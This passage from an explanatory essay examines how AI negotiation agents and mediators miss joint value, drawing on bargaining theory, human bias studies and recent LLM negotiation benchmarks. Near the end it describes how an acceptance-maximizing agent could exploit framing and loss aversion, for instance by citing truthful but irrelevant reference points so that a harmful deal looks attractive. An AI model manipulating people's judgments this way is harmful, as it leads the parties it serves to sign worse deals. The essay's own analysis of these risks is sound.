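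Van Essen gives a more realistic reason for the uncertainty. A buyer and a seller send prices to an intermediary, such as an online marketplace, which makes small random errors in reporting them. They trade if the reported bid is at least as high as the reported asking price. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and each error is at most 2 in either direction. In the only equilibrium in which they trade, the buyer bids about 51.8 and the seller asks about 48.2, which leaves a margin for error. As the errors shrink, both prices approach 50. This result also depends on symmetry, because both reported prices have the same kind of error.

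A mediator who can make many proposals may also arrive at a version of the Nash solution. *Mediation and the Nash bargaining solution* (Wilson, 2001) models a mediator who makes random proposals until both sides accept one. As the two sides lose less from delay, the result approaches a Nash solution that gives their gains different weights, which depend on how heavily each side discounts the future. An agent without an acceptance model could therefore end up with an efficient division, but differences in patience would affect who gets more.

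### How to tell which case applies

A high acceptance rate doesn't show which of the four conditions hold, so a company would have to test each one separately:

| Condition | Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance keeps rising with value | Vary the terms at random and record the answers | Acceptance levels off before the deals become efficient |
| Only value matters | Send the same terms with different wording | Acceptance changes with the wording |
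| The agent searches all deals | Check its choices against a full search on small test cases | The full search finds a draft with a higher predicted chance of success |
| The answers are independent | Ask both sides privately, even if one has already refused | The two sides agree more or less often than their separate chances imply |

Random variation in the drafts matters because an agent's ordinary records cover only the drafts it chose to send. If it always proposes the midway split, it never learns how people would respond to a better deal. To test whether the two sides' answers are independent, the company should compare drafts with similar predicted chances of acceptance. Among drafts that each side accepts half the time, both sides should sign about 25% if their answers are independent. If both sign 40%, the answers are positively related.

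The company also needs to know what each deal is really worth to the parties. The tests will be most reliable where the company can check the figures the parties report, for example against invoices or competing offers.

To check whether the draft is close to the Nash solution, the company would have to estimate each party's acceptance curve. If the curves are roughly straight lines, it should compare the points where acceptance falls to zero with the parties' actual outside options. A large gap means the agent is measuring gains from a disagreement point other than those outside options. If the curves are S-shaped, the company should collect more answers and re-estimate their steepness. A curve that becomes much steeper suggests that the party seemed unpredictable mainly because the agent had too little data.

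Sometimes the data won't show how much weight each party's gain deserves. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, study rules that can select a set of deals instead of one. One of these rules excludes a deal only if some alternative is better under every weighting the decision-maker considers reasonable. Suppose the company in the unequal case thinks the supplier's gain should have a weight between 40% and 60%. The rule then keeps every efficient deal that gives the supplier between 92 and 108 and the buyer the rest. The agent could show the parties this range and let them choose a deal within it.

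## How fixed-pie bias in human judgments hides better trades

An acceptance model learns from people's answers, including those based on a mistake about the other side. Fixed-pie bias is the best studied of these mistakes, and the unequal case shows how much both sides can lose because of it. The supplier's outside option is worth 60 and the buyer's is worth 20, so a midway split becomes acceptable to the supplier if the buyer adds a payment of 20. The supplier then gets 70 and the buyer 30, which is 10 more than each would get by walking away. If each side instead wins the issue it values more, the same payment leaves the supplier with 100 and the buyer with 60. Both gain 30 more from this trade, but an agent trained on what people usually sign may still propose the deal that gives them 70 and 30.

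### What negotiators get wrong about each other

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, compared negotiators' beliefs about the other side's interests with its actual interests. Most negotiators expected the other side to want the opposite of what they wanted on every issue. Thompson and Hastie distinguished two errors. In a fixed-sum error, a negotiator assumes that the other side has the same priorities, so there is nothing to trade. For example, a buyer who cares mainly about delivery assumes that the supplier does too. In an incompatibility error, a negotiator fails to notice that both sides want the same thing. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so correcting one may leave the other in place.

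An incompatibility error can lead two parties to compromise on an issue where they want the same thing. Suppose the supplier and the buyer must also agree on the contract's length, and both prefer two years to one. If each assumes that the other wants one year, they may settle on eighteen months and each feel that it has won something. According to Negotiation's *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2003), a newsletter article, 39% of pairs in one experiment failed to reach the outcome they both preferred on at least one of two such issues. Pairs that did reach it often believed they had beaten the other side.

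Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, pooled 32 experiments and found that agreements both sides like less than another available agreement were pervasive. Researchers can identify these agreements with certainty when they assign the payoffs in an experiment, but this is much harder with a real contract.

Thompson and Hastie (1990) concluded from a companion study that a false belief at the start need not hurt a negotiator who discovers the mistake early. They asked negotiators to think aloud and found six ways in which accurate negotiators differed from biased ones after five minutes of talk. The negotiators who learned early also earned more, though they may have been more skillful in other ways too.

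Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996) found in *Team negotiation* that joint profit was higher when at least one side was a team rather than one person. The parties exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately and made more trades. Teams of friends did worse at this than teams of people who weren't friends.

Researchers disagree about why the bias leads to poor deals. In *"Fixed Pie" a la Mode*, Pinkley, Griffith and Northcraft (1995) examined whether negotiators lack information about the other side or misread what they have. The answer affects how an agent should present its proposals. If the buyer doesn't know that the supplier cares most about payment, the agent can tell the buyer, provided the supplier agrees. If the buyer would still see a contest over a fixed amount after hearing this, the agent would have to work through the figures with the buyer.

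### From a false belief to a trained agent

A buyer who makes a fixed-sum error thinks the delivery date is worth 80 to the supplier and the payment date 20, so every combination of dates seems to give the two sides a total of 100. If the buyer gets its preferred delivery date and the supplier its preferred payment date, the trade seems to give the buyer 80 and the supplier only 20 before any side payment. The buyer expects a refusal and never suggests it. The supplier makes the same mistake in reverse. They meet in the middle on both dates, which adds another midway split to the company's records.

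This belief shouldn't make the buyer refuse the trade if someone else proposes it, because the buyer can see that it would get 60 instead of 30, whatever it thinks the supplier would get. To refuse, the buyer must also doubt its own gain. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes one source of such doubt, reactive devaluation, in which people value a concession less when an opponent makes it than when their own side does. If the supplier readily gives up the delivery date, the buyer may suspect a catch, such as a plan to reduce quality. If that suspicion lowers the trade's value to the buyer by more than 30, the buyer prefers the midway split.

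Both effects can distort the acceptance model's data. The first leaves few examples of trades, and the second lowers the ratings and acceptance rates of the trades that do appear, because people treat the other side's enthusiasm as a bad sign. The evidence for devaluation concerns an opponent's concessions, so the effect may be weaker when a neutral agent writes the draft.

Suppose a company's records contain 500 midway drafts with a side payment, of which both sides accepted 425, and ten trades, of which they accepted seven. The model estimates an 85% chance of acceptance for a midway draft and 70% for a trade. With only ten trades on record, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, so trades might even be accepted more often than midway drafts. But an agent that uses these estimates to maximize acceptance will send only midway drafts from then on, so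 it will never get the data to correct its estimate for trades.

The agent gives up most of the expected surplus for this apparent safety. The midway draft creates a combined surplus of 20, so at an 85% success rate it yields 17 on average. The trade creates a surplus of 80, so at a 70% success rate it yields 56 on average. The trade would yield more than the midway draft even if the parties accepted it only 22% of the time.

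A language model that learns to write contracts by imitating signed ones faces this problem more directly. It learns which terms are common, but signed contracts don't include trades that nobody proposed.

### Training a model on human deals

Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, argue that human deals fall well short of the efficient frontier (the set of Pareto-efficient outcomes), and that models trained to reproduce those deals fall short too. They blame people's fixation on first offers, their aversion to losses and their habit of accepting an early agreement instead of looking for a better one. Fixed-pie bias would have the same result, but they don't discuss it or test which cause is responsible.

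They propose to learn from human deals while steering toward a different goal. Their program produces a pair of payoffs, one for each party, and leaves open which contract terms would deliver them. It works as follows:

1. A neural network reads three numbers for each party (its payoff at the disagreement point, its budget and a priority weight) and condenses them into a description of the negotiation.
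2. A diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators, starts from a random pair of payoffs and removes the noise step by step. It learned to do this by predicting the noise that the researchers had added to recorded deals.
3. In the last part of this process, the program also shifts the pair at each step in whatever direction lowers a penalty.

In simplified form, the penalty is

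penalty = −α × (log of gain 1 + log of gain 2) + β × shortfall + γ × overshoot

The two logarithms add up to the logarithm of the Nash product, so a higher Nash product lowers the penalty. The shortfall measures how far a party falls below its disagreement payoff, and the overshoot measures how far the pair lies beyond the frontier. α, β and γ set the weight of each part. Singh and colleagues prove that with a large enough β, the program's final payoffs leave neither party worse off than with no deal. They also prove that it reaches the Nash solution under ideal conditions, which include a perfectly trained model.

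The researchers tested the program on 25,000 artificial negotiations and two datasets of human ones. In CaSiNo, people bargained over campsite supplies, and in Deal or No Deal, they bargained over books, hats and balls. The researchers left out negotiations that ended without agreement and scored each method by its Nash efficiency, which is its average Nash product as a percentage of the Nash solution's.

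| Method | Artificial | CaSiNo | Deal or No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of the recorded payoffs | 40.1% | 0.03% | 61.8% |
| Conditional GAN, another generative model | 39.6% | 0.00% | 68.4% |
| Diffusion model without steering | 24.3% | 5.6% | 67.5% |
| One correction at the end | 50.6% | 5.9% | 65.7% |
| Steering at every step | 59.3% | 45.7% | 88.1% |
| Steering only in the last part | 99.5% | 54.2% | 88.7% |

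A single correction at the end barely helped on CaSiNo because, Singh and colleagues explain, it moves a poor outcome to the frontier but not to the right point on it. Steering from the start did worse than late steering, especially on the artificial data, because the early estimates are still mostly noise. Without steering, at least one party got less than its disagreement payoff in 6.1% of the artificial cases and in none of the human ones. With late steering, this never happened.

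The very low scores make the deals look worse than they are, because Nash efficiency multiplies the two sides' gains. In the unequal case, the deal worth 70 and 30 gives gains of 10 and 10, a product of 100. The trade gives gains of 40 and 40, a product of 1,600. The first deal therefore has a Nash efficiency of 6.25%, though it captures 25% of the available surplus and 62.5% of the joint value.

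A more serious problem is that the penalty assumes a frontier, a quarter circle with a radius of 1, although Singh and colleagues say that their program doesn't need to know the frontier when it generates an outcome. The steered results on both human datasets imply that the best possible Nash product is 0.5, which is exactly what a quarter circle gives when both disagreement payoffs are zero. The 54% on CaSiNo therefore seems to measure the distance to an assumed ideal, which may be better or worse than the best deal a given pair of campers could have made with their food, water and firewood. On the artificial data, the program had the disagreement payoffs and the assumed frontier, so its 99.5% mainly shows that the steering works on an already well-specified problem, which a standard solver can solve exactly.

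Singh and colleagues also chose the program's settings by comparing results on the test data, which tends to make the final scores too high. When they varied just two settings on the artificial data, efficiency ranged from 2.5% to 20%, but it reached 99.5% after they adjusted the others as well.

The results also don't establish how much of the shortfall comes from people. Singh and colleagues don't report a Nash efficiency for the human deals. The models that simply imitated people scored over 60% on Deal or No Deal and almost zero on CaSiNo. If human bias were the whole explanation, people would have to be far worse at dividing items like firewood in CaSiNo than items like hats in Deal or No Deal. Differences in how the researchers prepared the two datasets, or in how well the models learned them, seem at least as likely an explanation.

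Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach requires knowing both sides' disagreement payoffs and priorities, and that so far it handles only two parties. But an agent with that information about the supplier and the buyer wouldn't need to imitate anyone's deals, and could use past answers only to estimate what each side will accept.

### When people knowingly refuse a better deal

Some people fully understand what a trade offers and still turn it down because they dislike how it divides the gains. More information won't change their answer, and an agent that treats their refusal as an error would be overruling them.

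*Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2009) reports what looks like this behavior. Pairs of students at the University of Bonn had ten minutes to divide four goods between them. They could write freely in a chat window, and they got nothing if they failed to agree. In one problem, both could see that one division would give them 45 points each and another would give them 46 and 75. Of the 43 pairs that reached agreement, 22 chose 45 each, 19 chose 46 and 75, and two chose a third division worth 66 and 40.

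In other rounds, the students saw only how each person ranked the possible bundles. They could still compare ranks, and the most equal division was often worse for both than some alternative. In those cases, they chose the most equal division in just 6 of 186 agreements. Herreiner and Puppe suspect that people accept an unequal improvement more easily when they can't tell how unequal it is in money. If so, an agent that shows each side the other's exact gain to correct fixed-pie bias could cause some new refusals. In a related article, *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (2009), they found that people cared much more about how they compared with the other person than about whether they would rather have had that person's goods.

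Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, got a different result. They had 112 people at the University of East Anglia play 22 bargaining games with changing partners. In each game, a pair had two minutes to chat and pick one of two or three deals, with both payoffs on the screen, and earned nothing without an agreement. These are six of the games with two deals:

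| Equal deal | Unequal deal | Chose equal | Chose unequal | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 60 and 120 | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| 50 and 50 | 60 and 240 | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| 40 and 40 | 40 and 120 | 5% | 93% | 2% |
| 60 and 60 | 40 and 120 | 64% | 30% | 5% |
| 50 and 50 | 40 and 120 | 32% | 59% | 9% |
| 50 and 50 | 40 and 240 | 30% | 61% | 9% |

In the first three games, nobody loses by moving from the equal deal to the unequal one, and almost every pair chose the unequal deal. In the last three, one person has to give something up, and the pairs were divided. Pairs also talked about fairness less often when both people would gain from the unequal deal.

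The two experiments are hard to reconcile. In the third game above, 93% of pairs took the unequal deal even though the poorer person gained nothing from it, so the poorer person's small gain in Bonn, a single point worth about four cents, doesn't seem to explain the difference. The students in Bonn had to find their deal among sixteen possible divisions of the goods, while those in East Anglia chose from a short list, so some pairs in Bonn may have overlooked the better division. The students in East Anglia also played many rounds, which may have made them more relaxed about losing out in one. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2001) gives some support to the East Anglia result. It found that people cared about the total and about the worst-off person, and that two leading theories of inequality aversion predicted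 badly when one option was better for everyone.

People may accept inequality more readily if they have an equal chance of coming out ahead. In the games with three deals, two of the deals were mirror images, such as 40 and 120 or 120 and 40. About a quarter of pairs in these games played rock-paper-scissors over the chat, and they almost always honored the result. In games with only one unequal deal, hardly any pairs played rock-paper-scissors.

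The list of options also affected what the pairs chose. When they could choose only between 50 each and a split of 40 and 120, 32% took the equal deal. When Galeotti and colleagues added the reverse split, 120 and 40, 46% did, apparently because the equal deal now looked like a compromise. An acceptance model trained on people's choices from menus of drafts may therefore overestimate how much they like the middle draft when it is offered alone.

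Dislike of inequality can't explain a preference for the midway draft (70 and 30) over the trade (100 and 60). The supplier gets 40 more than the buyer in both deals, and in both the two sides gain equally over their outside options. Inequality is a stronger objection when company rules forbid side payments, because the agent then can't even out the gains from a trade.

### An experiment to separate bias from preference

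Researchers could test the two explanations by starting each pair with the deal worth 70 to the supplier and 30 to the buyer, and letting it stand unless both prefer a replacement, much as in Raiffa's second round of talks. They would offer half the pairs the trade worth 100 and 60, and the other half the same dates with a larger payment, which would leave the supplier with 129 and the buyer with 31. Within each half, randomly chosen buyers would also see the supplier's payoff, while the rest would see only their own.

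| Replacement offered | If buyers misjudge the deal | If buyers dislike inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 60 | Showing the supplier's payoff reduces refusals | Few buyers refuse once they see it |
| 129 and 31 | Showing the supplier's payoff reduces refusals | Showing the supplier's payoff increases refusals |

Before answering, each buyer would estimate the supplier's payoff under both deals, to show the researchers who holds a fixed-pie belief. The offer would have to be final and the answer private. Otherwise a buyer might refuse 31 to hold out for more or to avoid looking weak. A third group could get the figures and a worked explanation of where the extra 60 comes from. If the explanation helps and the figures alone don't, buyers are misreading information they already have.

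The company could use the results to decide how to respond to refusals. If buyers misjudge the deal, the agent should explain it better and keep proposing trades, and the company should stop treating the old refusals as a reliable guide to what buyers want. If a buyer understands the figures and still refuses 31, the agent should respect that preference. It can then propose a smaller payment to the supplier, since the trade creates 60 of extra value and the refused deal gave this buyer only 1 of it.

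## How much joint value AI negotiators and mediators miss

Pairs of AI agents also miss joint value. Researchers can measure how much because they set the agents' preferences themselves and can compute the best available deal. In most of these tests, the agents almost always reach a deal quickly, but it falls well short of the best one.

### Quick agreements in AgenticPay

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which AI agents shop online, order food, hail rides or rent apartments. A quarter of the tasks have one buyer and one seller, and the rest have competing buyers, competing sellers or both. Each agent is given figures for what the product and the contract terms are worth to it and told to keep them confidential. The two sides exchange messages and full draft contracts for up to 20 rounds, and they reach a deal when both submit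 the same contract.

For one buyer and one seller, the best possible result is

maximum joint surplus = buyer's base value − seller's base cost + the highest combined value of each non-price term

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a lamp with slow delivery, and the seller would accept as little as 70. Fast delivery is worth 12 more to the buyer and costs the seller 5 more. The maximum joint value is 37, with 30 from the sale and 7 from fast delivery. The price doesn't affect this total because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. A pair that agrees on a price but leaves delivery slow gets 30 of the 37, or 81%.

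In the agreed contracts, the five models' averages ranged from 57% to 67% of the possible surplus, so they missed 33% to 43%. In the equal case, where the supplier and the buyer could raise their joint value by 100, from 60 to 160, that would mean reaching 117 to 127.

| Model playing both sides | Talks that timed out | Share of maximum surplus, counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.6% | 54% |
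| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 5.7% | 35% |
| InternVL3-38B | 8.2% | 29% |

GPT-5.4 timed out less than half as often as Claude but captured slightly less surplus. Timeout rates also understate how often the agents failed. Gemini's agreed contracts captured 67% of the maximum surplus on average, so its overall figure of 54% implies that roughly a fifth of its tasks ended without a valid deal. Very few of those were timeouts. In most, the agents had probably agreed to a contract that left one side worse off than no deal, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure. The same calculation for InternVL3 suggests that about half of its tasks failed.

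Few agreements were both efficient and balanced. Liu and colleagues count a deal as near-efficient if it comes within five percentage points of the maximum, and as balanced if the two sides' shares of the maximum, multiplied together, reach at least 0.20. In a fully efficient deal, the smaller share must therefore be at least 28%. No model met both tests in more than 8.9% of its agreements. Claude found more of the available value than GPT-5.4, but more often divided it lopsidedly. Claude's agreements were near-efficient 21.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4, but the two models met both tests at almost the same rate (8.5% and 8.1%).

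Some of the shortfall comes from how Liu and colleagues set up their test. When several buyers or sellers compete, the test compares each deal with the best that any pair in the market could have made, so an agent that negotiates perfectly with the wrong partner still falls short. This can't be the main explanation, since Gemini captured only 58% when there was one buyer and one seller, compared with 52% in the larger markets. The agents were also told to hide the preferences that the other side needed to know to suggest a trade. Before each message, they wrote private notes estimating the other side's price limit and tactics, but the notes had no entry for which terms the other side cared about most. This omission may have steered the agents toward haggling over price.

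### Compared with a random deal

A figure like 60% of the maximum is hard to judge without knowing how well a careless negotiator would do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide such a comparison in *Mind or Message?*, using 160 negotiations between AI agents over job offers and supplier contracts. Each negotiation had five issues with five options apiece, so a program could score all 3,125 possible deals. The agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, in about six turns. Their deals lost 20.5% of the available joint value on average, and only 0.7% were Pareto-efficient.

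Li and colleagues then calculated what would happen if someone drew a deal at random from all those that both sides would accept:

| | AI agents | Random acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Pareto-efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Best option chosen on the issue where both sides want the same thing | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents beat the random draw on joint value by a small but statistically clear margin. On the other two measures, the difference could be due to chance. A random draw does better than it sounds because the requirement that both sides accept already removes many bad deals. In the equal case without side payments, a random choice among the dates that both the supplier and the buyer would accept has an average joint value of about 114, compared with 100 for the midway split.

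The 0.7% somewhat overstates the failure, because a deal that is one step away from efficient on one minor issue counts as inefficient here, while AgenticPay allows a margin of five points. The loss of 20.5% isn't directly comparable with AgenticPay's 33% to 43% either, because Li and colleagues appear to measure the loss against all the points in a deal, and Liu and colleagues only against the surplus, meaning the gain over walking away. In the equal case, for example, the midway split loses 37.5% of the joint value but 60% of the surplus.

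Failing to notice a shared interest looks like the incompatibility error that Thompson and Hastie found in people. To find its source, Li and colleagues gave a model fixed transcripts and asked which issue mattered most to a given negotiator in each. They told the model that it had its own stake in deals of this kind and varied only that stake. The model named the right issue 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched the negotiator's, but 51.6% of the time when they were reversed. It was evidently filling gaps in the evidence with its own priorities. A neutral proposer has no stake to project, so it may avoid this mistake.

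However, agents that made better guesses about the other side did not reach much better deals. In the half of the negotiations where the agents understood each other best, they lost 20.0% of the joint value, against 21.3% in the other half. Permission to lie also made little difference. Agents told to describe their priorities truthfully lost 19.5%, and agents free to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. So AgenticPay's agents might not have done much better if they had been allowed to discuss their preferences openly. Li and colleagues tested only two families of models, on artificial scenarios with a very regular structure.

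Part of any such loss may be unavoidable. These studies define the maximum as what someone who knew both sides' preferences could achieve, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that bargainers with private information can't always reach that maximum. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a second benchmark for simulated supply-chain bargaining, based on how well fully rational negotiators would do with the same private information. Its main finding is that more capable models create more of the possible surplus and are less likely to sign contracts that leave them worse off than no deal.

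### AI agents and business students

The best models can do considerably better than AgenticPay's results suggest. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts exercises from negotiation courses at a US business school. In one, a firm and a consultant negotiate a start date, division, city, monthly salary, signing bonus and housing allowance. Both care about money, but the firm also gains more if the consultant joins certain divisions, and the consultant, who has debts to pay, prefers a signing bonus to the same amount in salary. They can therefore increase their joint value by conceding on some issues in return for gains on others.

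Twenty-three pairs of students who were finishing the course captured an average of 87.4% of the maximum surplus. Zhu and colleagues then ran the same exercise with pairs of identical AI agents, 20 times per model. GPT-5 (96.0%), Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 captured significantly more than the students. Claude Opus 4.5 (80.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (75.4%) captured significantly less.

They also tested the agents with extra software that made each one keep track of what the other side seemed to want and plan its next move. With this help, no model did significantly worse than the students. But these averages include only negotiations that ended in a verified agreement, and some models reached fewer of them with the extra software. If the other negotiations count as zero, the picture changes:

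| Model | Share per deal, without and with the software | Deals in 20 attempts | Share per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% and 97% | 19 and 19 | 91% and 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% and 90% | 19 and 20 | 76% and 90% |
| Grok 3 | 85% and 96% | 19 and 15 | 81% and 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% and 86% | 20 and 12 | 75% and 52% |

Planning improved Claude's deals without reducing the number of agreements. With planning, Gemini 2.5 Flash made better deals but so few of them that it captured less surplus overall. Some of the missing deals may be reporting failures, since an agreement counted only if both agents reported it in the required format. Even so, a company would need to consider both the quality and the number of signed deals. If it looked only at quality, it would have chosen the planning software for Gemini, while if it looked only at the number signed, it would have rejected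 the software for Grok 3 and had no preference for GPT-5.

The comparison with people also has limits. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and dropped those that couldn't reliably complete this same exercise or walk away from a negotiation in which no good deal existed, which left a select group of 13. The students all came from one school, though they had just taken a negotiation course. Zhu and colleagues also had students bargain directly against GPT-5, but mainly measured who got the larger share.

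It isn't clear why AI agents did so much better here than in AgenticPay. The models were different, AgenticPay's tasks included product photos and crowded markets, and its agents had to keep their preferences confidential. A single percentage for the joint value AI negotiators miss would be misleading, because the loss depends heavily on the model and the task.

### An AI mediator in angry disputes

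The agents so far each bargained for one side. Hale and Gratch tested mediators, which stood between the parties and so were closer to the position of an agent that proposes deals. The mediators were tested in 164 disputes over the online purchase. An AI played the buyer, who believed they had received the wrong basketball jersey, and a human played the seller. Each dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were crowd workers without professional training. Both kinds of mediator had instructions to help the parties reach agreement and to look for terms that were good for both.

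| Mediator | Disputes | Settled | Ended in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 29 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 27 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 21 | 58.0% |

The differences are not statistically significant. Because the groups are so small, the AI mediator's true walk-away rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 percentage points lower than the human mediators' to 8 points higher. Researchers would need about 390 disputes per group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points.

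The mediators' behavior differed much more clearly. The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. The AI tended to propose specific packages, such as an apology from the buyer in return for store credit and the removal of the seller's review. The examples from human mediators are closer to general advice that both sides would have to compromise. The human mediators earned a larger bonus when a settlement realized more of the possible joint gain, so they had a reason to try harder. However, Hale and Gratch used a language model to classify the messages, and the AI's messages usually did several things at once, which gave them more chances to count as suggesting a trade.

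It is less clear whether these suggestions created value. Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI mediator's advantage in joint points grew as the two sides' priorities diverged. It did, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The corresponding result was significant for the seller's points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). Since a walk-away counts as zero points for both sides, a higher joint score could also come from more settlements rather than better ones. The comparison also left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that an AI mediator creates more value than no mediator.

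The disputes may have had little room for creating joint value. On Hale and Gratch's measure of room for trades, the supplier and the buyer score 0.53. A jersey seller with the average preferences in the experiment would score only about 0.08, because both sides cared most about the refund. Individual sellers varied, but a contract with more room for trades might have tested the mediator better.

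Another limitation is that the buyer was always GPT-4o with the same preferences, so the mediator never had to help two people. More than half of these disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with about one in five in the collection of disputes that Hale and Gratch took the scenario from. Two people might have been easier to bring to an agreement, or might have responded differently to a machine's suggestions.

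### Testing whether the target causes the loss

These results show that a high agreement rate is poor evidence of a good deal. Li and colleagues recommend comparing agents' deals with the other deals that were possible, because neither the transcript nor a satisfaction survey would reveal the lost value. But the results don't show that aiming for acceptance causes this loss. AgenticPay instructs the buyer to look for a good deal and the seller to maximize profit within reason, and nobody trained either to get as many agreements as possible. Its agents might miss trades because they bargain for one side, keep secrets, focus on price or can't do the necessary reasoning. A neutral proposer trained to get its proposals accepted would have only some of these problems.

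To isolate the effect of the target, researchers would have to train the same model on the same data in two ways. They could proceed like this:

1. They write several hundred two-party contracts in which a program can score every possible deal. In many of them, the obvious compromise should waste value. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) sets out a suitable task in a plan for an experiment. Two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. Each values one good at 2 per unit and the other at 1, in opposite order. Splitting both goods evenly is worth 300 in total, while giving each agent the good it prefers is worth 400.
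2. They send randomly chosen drafts to paid participants, whose earnings depend on the deal, and record each side's private answer.
3. They train two copies of one model on these records. One copy gets a reward of 1 if both sides accepted a draft and 0 otherwise. The other gets a reward equal to the draft's joint value, whatever the answers were. A third copy gets no training.
4. All three copies write drafts for new contracts and new participants. They choose every term except the side payment, which a fixed formula sets so that both sides gain equally.

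Without the formula in the last step, people might find the drafts from the copy trained on joint value unfair and refuse them, and researchers could mistake these refusals for resistance to efficient terms. Researchers should also repeat the training several times, since two copies can differ by chance.

The main result would be the surplus per proposal, counting refusals as zero, alongside the acceptance rate and the surplus per signed deal. If the copy trained on acceptance gets more deals signed but produces much less surplus than the copy trained on joint value, the training target is responsible for the difference. If both copies miss the same amount of surplus, the cause is something else, perhaps what the model knows about the parties or how well it searches for deals.

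A second round with simulated participants would help explain a gap. The researchers could program these participants so that the more they gain from a deal, the more likely they are to accept it, with no leveling off. An efficient draft would then also be the most acceptable one, so a well-trained copy should find it under either target. If the copy trained for acceptance misses value with people but not with the simulated participants, it has learned to accommodate something in human answers, such as fixed-pie bias or a taste for familiar compromises. If it misses value with both, the researchers should first check the training for faults.

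## How framing, anchoring and loss aversion can win acceptance for worse deals

People respond to how a draft describes its terms as well as to the terms themselves. In the equal case, suppose each side wins the issue it values more and the buyer pays the supplier 45, which leaves the buyer with 35. Suppose also that the buyer's expiring contract was worth 20 to it. The agent could truthfully tell the buyer that the new deal is worth 15 more than the old contract, or that it is worth 45 less than an equal division of the 160. The buyer will probably be more willing to sign if it hears only the first comparison. Because the deal is the same either way, a yes that depends on the description is weak evidence that the deal is good for the buyer.

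### Gains and losses

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Economists often use a factor of about 2.25. Imagine that the supplier could get a longer contract, worth 15 to it, in return for a stricter warranty that costs it 10. The exchange is worth 5, but with losses weighted 2.25 times it feels like a bad one:

felt value = 15 − 2.25 × 10 = −7.5

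The supplier refuses. Someone with this weighting turns down every exchange in which the gain is larger than the loss but less than 2.25 times as large. The supplier would still accept the main trade with the buyer, because moving to it from the midway split gains the supplier 40 on payment and loses it only 10 on delivery. That feels like a gain of 17.5 instead of 30. A long contract also has room for many smaller trades, and these are more likely to be refused.

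Whether something counts as a gain or a loss depends on the reference point, which is whatever the person compares it with. Here is how the deal worth 35 might feel to a loss-averse buyer:

| Compared with | Gain or loss | How it feels |
|---|---|---|
| The expiring contract, worth 20 | +15 | +15 |
| The buyer's outside option, worth 30 | +5 | +5 |
| The midway split, worth 50 | −15 | −33.75 |
| An equal division, worth 80 | −45 | −101.25 |

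A low reference point can even make a harmful deal look attractive. If the side payment rises to 55, the buyer gets 25 from the deal but would get 30 by walking away. The agent could still truthfully say that the deal gives the buyer 5 more than the old contract. That comparison is irrelevant because the old contract is ending, but a busy manager may not notice.

*Negotiating Rationally* (Neale and Bazerman, 1992) gives the example of a worker who earns $15 an hour, asks for $19 and is offered $17. The worker can see the offer as a gain of $2 over the $15 or a loss of $2 from the $19. In another example, managers chose between two plans for a car company that was about to close three plants and lay off 6,000 people. One plan was certain to save 2,000 jobs. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 6,000 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. About 76% of managers chose the certain plan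 when the options were described in terms of jobs saved, but only about 22% did when the same options were described in terms of jobs lost.

This matters in negotiation because accepting a draft is usually the safe choice, while holding out for better terms is a gamble. Neale and Bazerman tested the effect in a simulated labor negotiation over five issues. They told half the negotiators that any concession from their opening offers was a loss to the people they represented, and the other half that any improvement on the current contract was a gain. The negotiators who thought in losses conceded less and reached fewer agreements. Those who thought in gains also judged the outcomes fairer so, as *Project Deal* also suggested, a company can't rely on asking people afterwards whether they got a fair deal.

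An acceptance-maximizing agent that learned from such answers would compare each draft with the worst alternative the reader is likely to take seriously. It might also learn to leave existing terms alone, since parties give more weight than they should to anything a draft takes away from them.

Framing can also help the recipient of a proposal. The agent could show the loss-averse supplier a single net figure of +5 instead of a gain of 15 and a loss of 10, and the supplier would then accept an exchange that benefits it. The acceptance rate rises whether the wording corrects a bias or exploits one, so the agent can't tell from the rate alone which has happened.

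### Opening numbers and the midpoint between them

People also tend to settle close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. One explanation is that they start from that number and stop adjusting too soon. Another is that they pay more attention to whatever fits the number. A buyer who reads that a townhouse costs $750,000 notices the spacious backyard and the oak floors, and the price begins to seem reasonable.

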